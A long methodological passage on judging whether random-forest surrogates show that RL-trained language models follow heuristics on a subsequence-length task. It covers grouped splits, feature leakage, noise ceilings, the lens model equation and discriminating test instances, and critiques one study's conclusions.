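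Brown and colleagues recommend reporting both scores. A pattern confined to one scene is still a flaw in a benchmark, because a model could exploit it. The grouped score is more informative for a surrogate, though, because a heuristic is a rule that a model can apply to new problems. Likewise, if questions share templates and the researcher wants to know whether a pattern carries over to new ones, all questions from the same template have to stay on the same side of the split.

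Sometimes nobody has recorded which cases are related. *Refnd* (Lavertu, Côté and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for peptides, short chains of amino acids that often have close relatives in the same dataset. It links peptides with similar enough sequences, then keeps each cluster of linked peptides together when splitting the data. A neural network's predictions of how well peptides inhibit bacteria correlated .664 with the measured values under a random split and .505 under the grouped split. A linear model's correlation fell from .599 to .516, so the neural network's apparent advantage disappeared.

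Two lists of numbers can also be closely related without looking alike. For this task, 2, 9, 4 and 110, 730, 350 are the same problem because their numbers come in the same order of size. Five different numbers have only 120 possible orders, so a few hundred such lists would contain many repeats. With ten numbers there are more than 3.6 million orders, so repeats would be rare. A researcher could group short lists by their order, or report the fit separately for test lists with and without a close match in training. Under one random split, Lavertu and colleagues' neural network had a correlation of .729 on test peptides with a very similar training peptide, but .498 on those without even a moderately similar one.

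With stricter grouping, links can chain together until one group contains most of the data. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) therefore set limits in advance for prompts linked by shared identifiers. It treated performance as impossible to estimate if one group held more than 20% of the records or if there were fewer than 25 groups for five folds. Grouping lists by length would create a different problem, because a forest can't extrapolate to answers larger than those in its training data. A poor score on lists longer than any it was trained on therefore wouldn't show that its success on familiar lengths came from a leak.

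### Leaks through the features

Even with a correct split, the fit can be inflated if a feature contains the answer. Suppose a benchmark asks whether a lamp or a desk is closer, and "lamp" is correct in 80% of the training questions about that pair. A poorly designed feature might record how often the current question's correct answer was also correct in those training questions. Its value would be 0.8 if the answer is "lamp" and 0.2 if it is "desk", so the forest could get the answer from the feature alone. Brown and colleagues identified several lookups of this kind and excluded them from their reported scores.

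A simple check is to shuffle the correct answers in the held-out fold and recompute the features. No feature value should change. A feature that depends on the held-out answer fails, because its value changes, for example from 0.8 to 0.2 when "lamp" is swapped for "desk". The share of training questions whose answer is "lamp" passes, because it is computed only from training answers.

For a surrogate, the same check means shuffling the model's outputs. Alam and Rastogi's features pass because they depend only on the numbers in the list. A feature such as "the model's average answer to lists of this length" would pass only if the researcher calculated it from training instances. Features taken from the response would fail. The number of rows the model listed, for example, would often equal the length it reported. Pacheco and colleagues warn of a similar problem in the port data, which included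 waiting and operating times that add up exactly to the total stay.

The check can't detect a feature that happens to calculate the correct answer from the input. Such a feature isn't a leak, because anyone could compute it for a new list before the model answers, but it makes a high fit harder to interpret.

### How much evidence remains

Alam and Rastogi tested each forest on about 107 lists with 256 runs each, or 27,392 answers. These answers carry far less information than 27,392 separate problems would. If the forest misjudges a list, it tends to be wrong about all of that list's runs in the same direction. Survey statisticians use a formula for this situation:

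effective sample size = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of answers, m is the number of runs per list, and ρ is the share of the variance in the forest's errors that is shared by runs of the same list. The effective sample size is 107 if ρ is 1, and still only about 213 if ρ is 0.5.

With 107 independent cases, a standard approximation gives a 95% margin of error of about ±0.08 for an R² of 0.741 and about ±0.05 for an R² of 0.867. Treating every answer as independent would make these margins 16 times too small.

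The margins don't account for which lists the forest happened to be trained on. Alam and Rastogi split the data with scikit-learn's *GroupShuffleSplit*, which sets aside a chosen fraction of the groups for testing. It can draw many random splits, but they used one. In the port data, the grouped R² had a standard deviation of 0.144 across the 25 splits, so a single split could easily have given 0.06 or 0.35. With the leaky row split, the standard deviation was only 0.005, so a score can be stable across splits and still be inflated.

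Repeated grouped cross-validation makes better use of the lists. The researcher divides the 428 lists into five folds of about 86, trains on four and predicts the fifth, and does this until each fold has been predicted once. The score is then based on all 428 lists instead of 107. Repeating the process with new divisions shows how much the result depends on the split. However, every repeat uses the same 428 lists, so the spread between repeats doesn't show how much the fit would change with new lists.

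A bootstrap over instances estimates that uncertainty. The researcher draws 428 lists at random from the 428, with replacement, and includes all the runs and predictions for each list drawn. The researcher calculates R² for this sample, repeats the draw thousands of times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) resamples questions instead of answers for this reason, and it uses the same resamples for both methods when it compares two. Shared resamples would also suit a comparison of the answer-only and answer-plus-format models, because a list that is hard to predict may be hard for both, and some of the chance variation would cancel.

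Using the test data to choose features can slightly inflate the fit. To shorten their list of features, Alam and Rastogi ranked them by importance on the training data and tried keeping the top 1, 2, 3 and so on. They chose the smallest number whose R² on the test lists was within 0.01 of the full set's, with a similar limit for MAE. With only 107 test lists, a small set can meet those limits by luck. Its score on those lists will then be slightly too good, but the full set's score isn't affected.

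This bias is usually much smaller than the leak from splitting up an instance's runs. Pacheco and colleagues found signs of it when they tuned models by choosing the settings with the best of 50 noisy validation scores. Tuning separately for each set of features gave slightly worse test results than reusing one set's settings in 11 of 18 comparisons, but the typical prediction error changed by an average of 0.055 hours.

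To avoid the bias, a researcher can choose the number of features by grouped cross-validation within the training lists, then use the test lists once. Another option is to choose on one half of the data, score on the other, and swap. *Forty Questions* (2026) did this to find questions whose one-word answers reveal which language model wrote them. Ten selected questions identified the model 81.1% of the time, compared with 67.5% for ten random ones, so selection still helped on fresh samples. But only four of the first ten questions chosen were the same in both halves. A short list of features could be just as unstable, even if its R² is not inflated.

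## How well could any set of features predict the answers?

A model can give different answers to the same list. Because the list's features are the same in every run, they can at best predict the model's average answer, not the differences between runs. This sets an upper limit on R², called the noise ceiling, which is low when the model's answers are inconsistent. Reinforcement learning tends to make answers more consistent, so it can raise R² even if the model relies on the features no more than before.

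### Deriving the ceiling

The variance of a model's answers has two parts:

total variance = variance between instances + variance within instances

The first part is the variance, across instances, of the model's average answer to each instance. The second is the variance across runs of the same instance, averaged over all instances. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) applies this split to test scores, but it holds for any numerical answer.

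The model in the earlier example answers 3, 3, 3 and 2 for one list and 5, 5, 4 and 5 for another. Its average answers are 2.75 and 4.75, so the variance between lists is 1. Within each list, the answers have a variance of 0.1875 around their average, so the total variance is 1.1875.

A surrogate makes the same prediction for every run of a list. Its mean squared error on that list is the variance of the runs plus the squared gap between its prediction and the model's average answer. A perfect surrogate closes the gap, but the variance of the runs remains. R² is 1 minus the error divided by the total variance, so its highest possible value is

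noise ceiling = between / (between + within)

For the two lists, this ratio is 1/1.1875, or about 0.84. Statisticians call it the intraclass correlation, and *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) uses it to measure how similar a language model's repeated attempts at a coding problem are to each other.

The ceiling can make two models look very different when they depend on the features equally. The numbers in this example are invented.

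| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Variance between instances | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Variance within instances | 4 | 0.1 |
| Noise ceiling | 0.11 | 0.90 |
| Fit if the features capture 80% of the predictable part | 0.09 | 0.72 |

Training only made the model repeat its own answers, but a researcher who saw just the last row might conclude that it had taught the model to follow the features.

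Neuroscientists ran into this problem because a neuron responds differently each time an animal hears the same sound. Schoppe, Harper and colleagues (2016) point out in *Measuring the Performance of Neural Models* that a correlation of 0.5 between predicted and recorded responses could come from an excellent model of noisy data or a rather poor model of clean data.

A language model's answers can vary enough between runs to limit how well any set of features could predict them. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) gave three language-model agents the same data samples several times and recorded whether they concluded that returns were predictable. Variation between runs on the same sample made up 26%, 41% and 46% of the variance in the three agents' decisions under fixed conditions. Therefore, no function of the sample could have predicted single decisions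 with an R² above about 0.74, 0.59 and 0.54.

### What training does to the ceiling

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, describes two competition problems that show how training can raise the ceiling on prediction. A small language model solved each of them in 14 of 128 attempts. After RLVR, it solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. Before training, the two success rates were identical, so no feature of the problems could have predicted any of the variation in success. After training, a feature that only distinguished the two problems could have reached an R² of about 0.70. The difference held when Yang split the attempts into halves of 64. The trained model solved the first problem 53 times in one half and 52 in the other, and never solved the second.

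These two problems are an extreme case, but other work also finds that reinforcement learning makes outputs more uniform. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) reports that the first word of models' responses became steadily more predictable during training, and that the responses grew more alike. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) counted the different ways Qwen2.5-3B solved problems and found fewer after RLVR in 14 of 15 comparisons. In the starkest case, the number of Python problems the model solved in more than one way fell from 73 of 128 to 22.

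Consistent answers raise the ceiling on prediction equally whether they are right or wrong. Yang found that a trained model could no longer solve 2% to 3% of the problems that the base model sometimes solved, and kept giving the same wrong answer instead.

Alam and Rastogi's accuracy curves suggest that their answer-only model was very consistent. One curve shows how often at least one of the runs on a list gave the correct length, and the other shows how often the most common answer was correct. The two curves nearly overlap for this model, so on almost every list, the correct length either was the most common answer or hardly ever appeared. Only a few lengths are plausible for a short list, so a model whose answers varied much would sometimes have given the correct one. The variance within lists was probably small, then, and the ceiling close to 1.

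If so, noise can't explain why this model had the lowest fit of the four trained models, 0.741. Its answers must have depended on something about the lists that the forest failed to capture. Dividing a fit by its ceiling gives the share of predictable variance that the features captured. Since the ceiling is at most 1, that share is at least as large as the fit. Apart from sampling error, the features therefore captured at least 74% to 87% of the predictable variance in the trained models' answers, depending on the model.

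### The base model's score

The comparison with the base model is much less secure. Alam and Rastogi's claim that RLVR "amplifies" heuristics implies that the base model relied on them less. But if the base model's ceiling was close to zero, its R² would have been about −0.002 no matter how much it relied on the features.

An ordinary amount of inconsistency in the answers wouldn't explain a score of −0.002. With the invented ceiling of 0.11, features that captured 80% of the predictable part would produce a fit of 0.09, and the forest had 256 runs per list to learn from. The ceiling would have to be far below 0.11 to account for the score.

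A few extreme answers could have lowered the ceiling that far. Suppose once in 1,000 answers, the base model gives a number from the list, such as 800, instead of its usual answer of about 4. These slips alone would add about 633 to the variance. If the ordinary answers had a variance of 1 between lists, the ceiling would be below 0.002. Yet the slips would add at most about 1.6 to the MAE, which doesn't square the errors. The base model's MAE of 2.745 is large for lists of at most 16 numbers and fits this explanation, although widely scattered ordinary answers could also produce it.

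Alam and Rastogi don't report a ceiling or the two variances needed to calculate it. Their appendix refers to a histogram of the forest's errors, which would show any extreme answers, but doesn't include it. A researcher could settle the matter by using the logs of each model's answers to calculate the variance between lists, the variance within lists, and the share of answers that are impossible, such as a length greater than the number of rows. If the base model's ceiling is 0.5, a fit of zero is good evidence that its answers didn't follow the features. If the ceiling is 0.002, the study has no useful baseline, and the trained models may have inherited their dependence on the features from the base model.

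The ceiling also depends on the choice of instances and on the sampling settings. Alam and Rastogi trained and tested the language models on different ranges of list length, so the 428 test lists covered only some of the lengths from 5 to 16. With a narrower range of lengths, the answers usually vary less between lists, which lowers the ceiling. Alam and Rastogi sampled at a temperature of 0.6. Temperature controls how random each answer is, so a lower setting would probably have made the answers more consistent and raised the ceiling.

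### Removing or measuring the noise

The simplest remedy is to compare the surrogate's predictions with the model's average answer to each instance. Averaging 256 runs divides the variance within instances by 256. In the invented example, the base model's ceiling would rise from 0.11 to 0.97 and the trained model's from 0.90 to almost 1. The fits would then be 0.78 and 0.80, correctly showing that the two models depend on the features about equally. Alam and Rastogi already have the 256 runs, so they could do this without running the models again.

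Extreme answers can still distort an average. In the example with slips of 800, the slips would add a variance of about 2.5 even after averaging, which is more than the variance of 1 between lists. The median or the most common answer would not be affected by them, although the most common answer can depend on chance when two answers are nearly tied.

A researcher who wants to keep single answers as the target can estimate the ceiling instead. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, compared several ways of doing this for brain recordings. Two of them suit repeated answers from a language model:

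- *Variance components.* The variance of the instance averages slightly overstates the variance between instances, because each average still contains some noise. The researcher corrects this by subtracting the variance within instances divided by the number of runs.
- *Split halves.* The researcher divides each instance's runs into two random halves, averages each half, and correlates the two sets of averages across instances. If the correlation is r, the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), estimates the highest R² for averages over all the runs.

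Both methods underestimate the ceiling for averages if the repetitions differ systematically, as they do when each comes from a different person's brain. Maier and colleagues recommend the first method and treat its result as a lower bound in such cases. Language models are easier to study in this respect because, as Wang notes, they can answer the same question many times independently, whereas people can't completely forget their previous thoughts.

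For single answers, the correlation between two runs across instances directly estimates the ceiling on R². The ceiling on the correlation between the surrogate's predictions and the answers is the square root of that value, which is higher. Maier and colleagues cite earlier work showing that researchers often confuse the two ceilings.

Hoffman found that a weighted sum predicted a judge's ratings better (.937) than the judge's own second attempt did (.876). The judge's consistency limited the formula's correlation to the square root of .876, or about .936, rather than to .876 itself, so the weighted sum had captured practically everything that was predictable in the ratings.

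### Completeness

Dividing the fit by the ceiling gives the share of the predictable variance that the surrogate captures. Neuroscientists use an equivalent measure, which *Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex* calls the fraction of explainable variance explained. Economists have a more general version. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, define the completeness of a theory as

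completeness = (naive error − theory's error) / (naive error − lowest possible error)

The naive error is the error of a simple baseline. If the baseline always predicts the mean and error is measured as squared error, completeness equals R² divided by the noise ceiling.

One of their tests used 8,906 answers from 179 students, who stated the smallest certain payment they would accept in place of each of 50 lotteries. The baseline, which predicted each lottery's expected value, had a mean squared error of 103.81. Cumulative prospect theory, a theory of how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities, had an error of 67.38. People disagreed so much about the same lottery that even the best possible prediction had an error of 65.58. Prospect theory was therefore (103.81 − 67.38) / (103.81 − 65.58), or 95%, complete.

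Fudenberg and colleagues also tested a theory of how people play unfamiliar games. It predicted the wrong move 49% of the time in one set of games and 44% in another, but the second set was easier to predict. The theory was about equally complete in both, at 68% and 67%.

To find the lowest possible error, they used a lookup table that predicted each answer as the average of the other answers to the same lottery. Using other answers to the same instance inflates a surrogate's fit when runs of that instance end up on both sides of a split, but it is useful here because the aim is to find out how predictable the answers are, not whether the features predict them. The surrogate still needs a grouped split, which makes its task harder than the table's. A forest trained on 321 lists may therefore have a higher error than the table on new lists, even if its features are perfect.

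The ratio is unreliable when the ceiling is low. With a ceiling of 0.11, an error of 0.05 in the fit becomes an error of 0.45 in the ratio, so it is best to report the fit and the ceiling too. A ratio near 1 is also not very informative if the surrogate is flexible enough to fit almost any pattern. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore measures restrictiveness alongside completeness. Restrictiveness is higher for theories that rule out more of the patterns people could conceivably have shown.

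### Variation between prompts

A ceiling based on repeated runs of a prompt applies only to that exact wording. If rewording the prompt changes the answers, a researcher who wants to explain the model's behaviour in general has to count that variation as noise too. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) explains how to do this with generalizability theory, a method from educational testing that divides the variance in scores among several sources.

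In Kishore's example, three language models rate 120 written requests under four wordings of the instructions, with five runs of each combination. The data are simulated, so the numbers only illustrate the method. A linear mixed model estimates how much of the variance in the ratings comes from each source. Differences between the requests account for 67.5% and variation between runs for 6.7%. Much of the rest arises because the ranking of the requests changes with the model and the wording.

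Runs with the same prompt and model agree almost perfectly, with a typical reliability of .93. But a single rating has a reliability of only .74 as a guide to how other acceptable prompts and models would rank the requests. Averaging five runs raises this only to .78, while averaging one run from each of the four wordings raises it to .84. The equivalent for the subsequence task would be to ask about each list in several wordings and estimate how much the wording changes the answer.

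Kishore also built a bias towards longer requests into the simulated ratings. The ratings were still highly reliable because the bias was consistent. The bias showed up only when Kishore regressed the difference between the models' and the human ratings on length. A consistent bias counts as predictable variance, so it raises the ceiling.

### What a low fit can mean

A low fit does not show that a model reasons, even though a high fit suggests that it follows heuristics. A model that picked a length at random would also have a fit of about zero. The base model's low score is therefore no evidence that it reasoned at first and that training then replaced its reasoning with shortcuts.

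Noise is the first explanation to check, and the ceiling shows whether noise alone could account for the result. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) measured how much irrelevant text in the prompt changed language models' accuracy on each question, and found almost no correlation between the effects on different models. On one benchmark, noise alone couldn't explain this, because the measurements were reliable enough that a true correlation of .30 would have appeared as at least .22.

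If the ceiling is high and the fit is low, the features may be the wrong ones. In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, Duan (2026) tried to predict which difficult mathematics problems a language model would solve more often after further training. Versions of the model trained by different groups mostly improved on the same problems, so the gains were highly predictable in principle, with a correlation ceiling of 0.94. Duan had a language model label each problem by topic, type of answer, number of steps and other readable properties. Together, the labels captured only 2% of the explainable variance. The gains of one other trained version predicted a new version's gains much better, with an average correlation of 0.52. A model can likewise follow a crude cue that nobody thought to measure, and researchers can run further tests to look for one.

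The surrogate may also be unable to imitate the rule, even with the right features. Suppose a model always answered with the last digit of the sum of the numbers in the list. Alam and Rastogi's features include the list's length and mean, which together determine that digit. But the digit changes whenever the sum changes by 1, and a forest trained on a few hundred lists can't learn such a pattern by splitting features at thresholds. Its fit would be about zero, even though the model would be following a consistent rule that has nothing to do with increasing subsequences.

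## Would a model that solved the problem correctly look different?

A model that always answered correctly would also have a high R² if the features predicted the correct answers well. Alam and Rastogi's features may well do so, because several come from methods that often find the correct length. Their R² alone therefore can't show that the models followed heuristics, and the models' mistakes are better evidence.

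### The fit of a perfect solver

The correct answer to an instance depends only on the instance. If a model always answers correctly, a forest trained on its answers is identical to one trained on the correct answers and gets the same R². This R², called the ground-truth fit, is the score that the same features and regressor reach when the target is the correct answer instead of the model's output.

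In the coin task with coins of 1, 5 and 10, for example, the greedy rule always gives the correct answer. A forest with that answer as a feature could predict a perfect solver's outputs almost exactly, and it would do equally well on a model that followed the greedy rule.

Alam and Rastogi describe their features as "input-only", but such features can still contain information about the answer, because calculating them from the numbers alone can involve some or all of the steps needed to find the longest increasing subsequence.

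### How close the features come to the answer

Two of the features improve on the greedy rule by letting it undo a choice, either once or twice. A number too small to add can replace an earlier, larger one, and the rule then drops anything it had added after the replaced number. For the list 797, 476, 335, 452, 606, the plain greedy rule gives a length of 1. With one replacement, 476 replaces 797 and 606 follows it, for a length of 2. With two, 335 then replaces 476, and 452 and 606 follow, which gives the correct length of 3.

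Two more features use beam search, which goes through the list keeping a few promising partial subsequences and discarding the rest. Alam and Rastogi kept two for one feature and three for the other. On lists of at most 16 numbers, these searches probably often find the correct length.

The statistics of the patience-sorting tails also come close to the answer. The number of tails is always the correct length, so Alam and Rastogi left it out and described the remaining statistics as having "no direct LIS leakage", where LIS stands for longest increasing subsequence. But these include the tails' standard deviation and their slope, which is how steeply they rise from one to the next. If L tails are evenly spaced, their standard deviation is the slope times √((L² − 1)/12). Solving for L gives

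L = √(1 + 12 × (standard deviation / slope)²)

The tails in the example are 335, 452 and 606. Their standard deviation is about 111 and their slope is 135.5, so the formula gives 3.01. The formula is less accurate when the tails are unevenly spaced, but often still close enough. For tails of 100, 150, 500 and 900, it gives about 4.2 when the slope comes from a straight line fitted to them.

A forest can't divide one feature by another. It can only approximate the ratio with many thresholds, and about 321 training lists are too few for it to do this precisely. However, the beam-search and replacement features are already estimates of the length, so the forest can use them directly.

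### The missing control

A researcher can find the ground-truth fit by changing the target to the correct length and keeping the lists, features, forest settings and split the same. This takes almost no extra work, because the reward program already needed the correct lengths. Alam and Rastogi don't report this fit.

If the ground-truth fit were 0.95, a model that was always right would score higher than all four trained models, and a fit of 0.867 would not be evidence of heuristics. If the ground-truth fit were 0.50, a model that was always right would score 0.50, so a model that scored 0.867 would have to follow the features much more closely than the correct answers do.

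A high ground-truth fit would also make accurate models easier to predict than inaccurate ones, and three of the four trained models follow this pattern. The answer-only model had a fit of 0.741, and its most common answers were correct on about 58% of the lists. The fit and accuracy were 0.781 and about 63% for the exact-sequence model, and 0.841 and about 70% for the prefix model. Alam and Rastogi don't state which model the 58% belongs to, but it is almost certainly the answer-only model, because their matching sentence about activity scheduling starts from that model's scores.

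The answer-plus-format model is an exception to the pattern, since it was about as accurate as the answer-only model but had the highest fit, 0.867. The pattern among the other three is weak evidence, because three models would show it by chance one time in six and the differences in fit are no larger than the margins of error. The answer-plus-format model's answers seem to have followed the features more closely than the prefix model's, but were right less often. Reliance on a heuristic would explain that better than skill would.

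### The lens model equation

The lens model equation, which Goldberg used to compare clinicians with models of them, shows what to measure besides the two fits. It starts from the correlation r between the model's answers and the correct answers. The researcher runs two linear regressions on the same features, one to predict the correct answers and one to predict the model's answers. Each regression splits its target into a prediction and a residual, which is whatever the prediction misses:

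correct answer = prediction from the features + residual

model's answer = prediction from the features + residual

The correlation between the two answers can come from four pairings: prediction with prediction, residual with residual, and each prediction with the other regression's residual. In linear regression, residuals are uncorrelated with every feature, and therefore with any weighted sum of the features. The two mixed pairings are zero, which leaves

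r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

- Re is the correlation between the correct answers and their predictions. Its square is the ground-truth fit.
- Rs is the correlation between the model's answers and their predictions. Its square is the fit.
- G is the correlation between the two sets of predictions. It is 1 if the model weights the features in the same proportions as the correct answer does, and negative if the model mostly uses them in the wrong direction.
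- C is the correlation between the two residuals. It is positive if the model tends to answer higher than its own regression predicts on lists where the correct answer is also higher than the features predict.

The square roots appear because a prediction that accounts for Re² of the variance leaves a residual with variance 1 − Re². For a perfect solver, the two regressions are the same, so Rs equals Re, and G and C are both 1. The equation then gives r = Re² + (1 − Re²) = 1.

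Suppose Re is 0.95, Rs is 0.93 and G is 1. The values of Re and G are invented, but an Rs of 0.93 corresponds to a fit of about 0.865, close to that of the answer-plus-format model. With these values, the first term of the equation is 0.95 × 0.93, or about 0.88, and the two square roots multiply to about 0.115.

| Correlation with the correct answers (r) | Part carried by the features | Remainder | C |
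|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.8835 | 0.0665 | 0.58 |
| 0.88 | 0.8835 | −0.0035 | −0.03 |

The fit is the same for both models, as is the ground-truth fit. But the model with a C of 0.58 is often right where the features predict the wrong answer, while the features account for nearly all of the other model's accuracy.

A positive C doesn't prove that a model uses a sound method. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007) note in *Determinants of linear judgment* that C can differ from zero because the researcher left out a cue or because the cues are used nonlinearly. For example, if the features didn't include the longest rising run, a model that relied on it could have a positive C, because the longest rising run is related to the correct length.

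C also becomes harder to estimate as the features predict the correct answer better. An error of 0.03 in r changes C by about 0.26 when Re is 0.95, and by about 0.58 when Re is 0.99. If the features determine the answer completely, there is no residual left to correlate. It would therefore help to repeat the analysis without the beam-search, replacement and tail features. The simpler features would leave more of the correct answer unexplained, which would make it easier to detect a model that solved the problem.

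Random variation between runs adds to the residual and lowers C, so the regression should use the model's average answer to each list. Also, r isn't the same as accuracy, because a model that always answered one too high would have an r of 1 without ever being right.

The equation is exact only for linear regression, on the data used to fit it. A forest's predictions tend to be too close to the average, so its residuals usually correlate with its predictions, and the mixed pairings don't vanish. Yang, Thompson and colleagues (2013) had a similar problem with logistic regression in *The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses’ risk assessment judgements*. They asked 97 nurses for yes-or-no judgments of whether simulated patients were at risk of acute deterioration, and used a version of the equation that keeps all four pairings. A researcher using forests can likewise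 calculate all four on held-out lists. If the mixed pairings are large, the simple equation will give a misleading C.

### Human judges

Karelaia and Hogarth collected lens model statistics from 78 papers, covering 259 settings in which people made judgments from cues. The averages were as follows.

| Quantity | Average |
|---|---|
| Correlation of judgments with the truth (r) | .55 |
| Match between the two predictions (G) | .81 |
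| Predictability of the truth (Re) | .79 |
| Predictability of the judgments (Rs) | .80 |
| Correlation of the residuals (C) | .05 |

On average, the cues predicted people's judgments about as well as they predicted the truth, yet the judgments correlated only .55 with the truth. Equal fits are therefore not enough to show that a model solves the problem correctly, and a researcher also needs G and r.

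For a perfect solver, Rs equals Re in every setting, so the two would rise and fall together. Across the 259 settings, their correlation was only .08, though it reached .52 in studies outside the laboratory. A researcher could make the same comparison for a language model by repeating the regression on several tasks, some where the features predict the correct answers well and some where they don't. If the features still predicted the model's outputs well on tasks where they predicted the correct answers poorly, correct solving couldn't explain the fit.

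C is usually small for people. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) cites an average of .08 and leaves C out of its own analysis for that reason. But in Karelaia and Hogarth's data, C averaged .17 for experts and .03 for novices. It was also higher when people had to find the cues themselves (.13) than when researchers supplied them (.03), which suggests that people used information the researchers hadn't measured. A study of whether a language model solves a problem should include C, because a correct method that goes beyond the features would show up there.

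### Language models as judges

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, applied the equation to language models that judged whether a person or an AI had written each of a set of German chat messages. The cues were text properties such as sentence length, word length and the share of adjectives. They predicted the true author moderately well across 300 messages (Re = .56).

A model that judged correctly would have a G close to 1. After post-training, the stage that turns a language model into an assistant, most of the models had a G between about −.5 and −.6, which means they weighted the cues in the wrong direction. The human messages in this collection contained more long words and adjectives than the AI messages, but several post-trained models treated both as signs of AI writing. OLMo 2 was an exception, with a G of +.37. Qwen3 already had a G of −.53 before post-training.

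The correct-solver objection fails here, because a model that judged correctly could not have a strongly negative G. Laubrock also trained classifiers to identify the author from the models' internal activity. These classifiers had a G of .69 to .78, though we would expect a positive G because they were trained on the correct labels.

Some of the same models also judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Before post-training, they rated positive reviews as more truthful than negative ones. This one cue explained 41% to 90% of the variance in their judgments, even though those judgments were not much better than chance. Post-training removed most of this bias in all but one model. The models then tended to rate long, detailed reviews as genuine, although length and detail had almost no relation to whether a review was genuine.

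Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, come close to comparing models with ground truth. They gave five language models information about 600 loan applicants, half of whom a German bank had rated as good risks and half as bad, and asked the models to rate each one. They then used logistic regression to predict the bank's ratings and the models' ratings from the same 20 attributes, such as the size of the loan and the applicant's employment. The AUROC was .776 for the bank's ratings and between .907 and .944 for the models'.

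The language models' ratings were therefore much more predictable than a perfect copy of the bank's ratings would have been. They were also poor, agreeing with the bank on 44% to 54% of applicants, compared with 71.5% for a logistic regression trained on the bank's ratings. GPT-5.4-nano had the most predictable ratings and agreed with the bank least often, while Claude Haiku 4.5 had the least predictable ratings and agreed most often.

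The models' low agreement with the bank shows that they used the attributes badly, but the difference in AUROC isn't enough to show this. Two applicants with the same attributes can receive different ratings from a bank, whereas two identical lists always have the same correct length. The best possible judge of the applicants would rate both the same way, so its ratings would be perfectly predictable from the attributes even though the bank's are not. In tasks like this, a better fit to the model's outputs than to the ground truth may only mean that the model is more consistent.

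Weller and Barkett also compared how ten models and the European Court of Human Rights weighted 45 cues in 1,000 cases about the right to a fair trial. They measured the cosine similarity between each model's weights and the court's, which is 1 when the proportions are identical and negative when the weights mostly point in opposite directions. The similarity ranged from −.21 to .84 and correlated .85 with accuracy across the models and three versions of the prompt. On this task, the weights showed large differences in how the models used the same information, which the predictability of their decisions alone would not have shown.

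### Discriminating instances

A more direct way to tell a heuristic from a correct method is to test the model on discriminating instances, where the two give different answers. In the list 800, 100, 400, 200, 300, 50, 500, the longest increasing subsequence is 100, 200, 300, 500, which has length 4. Counting record highs would give 1, and measuring the longest rising run would give 2. If a model answers correctly on many lists like this, it can't simply be using either of those heuristics.

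However, a list that exposes simple heuristics may not expose better ones. The greedy rule with two replacements gets this list right. It replaces 800 with 100, adds 400, replaces 400 with 200, and then adds 300 and 500. Exposing it requires a different list, such as 900, 800, 700, 100, 400, 200, 300, 50, 750.

| Method | 800, 100, 400, 200, 300, 50, 500 | 900, 800, 700, 100, 400, 200, 300, 50, 750 |
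|---|---|---|
| Correct length | 4 | 4 |
| Record highs | 1 | 1 |
| Longest rising run | 2 | 2 |
| Greedy with one replacement | 3 | 1 |
| Greedy with two replacements | 4 | 2 |

On the longer list, the rule uses both replacements to get from 900 to 700, so it can't start again at 100. It can only add 750, for a length of 2.

If a model keeps giving the heuristic's answer on lists where that answer is wrong, this is strong evidence that it follows the heuristic. A correct solver wouldn't make these mistakes, and random errors would rarely match the heuristic so consistently.

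A single match proves little, though. On the shorter list, the heuristics in the table give 1, 2 and 3, so any answer that is too low matches one of them. The researcher should choose the heuristic in advance and count its matches over many lists. To see how many matches would occur by chance, the researcher can shuffle the wrong answers among lists with the same correct length and count again.

Many of Alam and Rastogi's 428 test lists probably already distinguish a correct model from one that relies on record highs or rising runs, because those heuristics often give the wrong length on random lists. Beam search fails on few lists, so a researcher would have to generate many and keep the ones on which it fails.

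In an experiment by Laubrock, chat messages served as discriminating instances because the cues that identify AI-written news tend to suggest the wrong answer in chats. He added 2,000 news texts, correctly labelled as human or AI writing, to a language model's training data. After training, the model judged news texts better but did worse than chance on the chats.

A classifier trained to detect AI-written news predicted which chats the model would label AI-written. Its scores correlated .68 with the model's answers, compared with .04 when the labels in the added training data were random. The model's mistakes on the chats therefore followed the cues it had learned from the news. Accuracy on the newspaper texts could not have revealed this, because the same cues led to correct answers there.

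### Can the features predict the mistakes?

Even without special instances, a researcher can check whether the features predict a model's mistakes by regressing its error (its answer minus the correct answer) on them. A perfect solver's error is always zero, and if a model uses a sound method but makes random mistakes, the features can't predict its error. If the features do predict the error, the model's mistakes are systematic.

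Alam and Rastogi's published figures allow a rough version of this test, using the correct length to predict the answer-only model's answers. The model's most common answer was wrong on about 42% of the lists, and on those lists the correct length hardly ever appeared among its 256 answers. The prediction would therefore be off by at least 1 about 42% of the time, giving an MAE of at least 0.42, compared with 0.269 for the forest.

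So the features predicted the model's answers better than the correct answers did. Even if the features were enough to work out the correct length of every list, the forest couldn't have reached an MAE of 0.269 unless the model's mistakes followed a pattern. The forest was scored on only about 107 of the 428 lists, and the model could by chance have got as few as 33% of those wrong. Even then, the MAE of the correct length would be at least 0.33.

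| Model | Lists where the most common answer was wrong | Forest's MAE |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only reward | 42% | 0.269 |
| Exact-sequence reward | 37% | 0.289 |
| Prefix reward | 30% | 0.227 |
| Answer plus format | about 42% | 0.209 |

The other three models show the same pattern, but the evidence is weaker. Their answers may have varied more between runs, in which case the correct length could have appeared fairly often on lists where it wasn't the most common answer. The logs of the individual answers would show whether it did.

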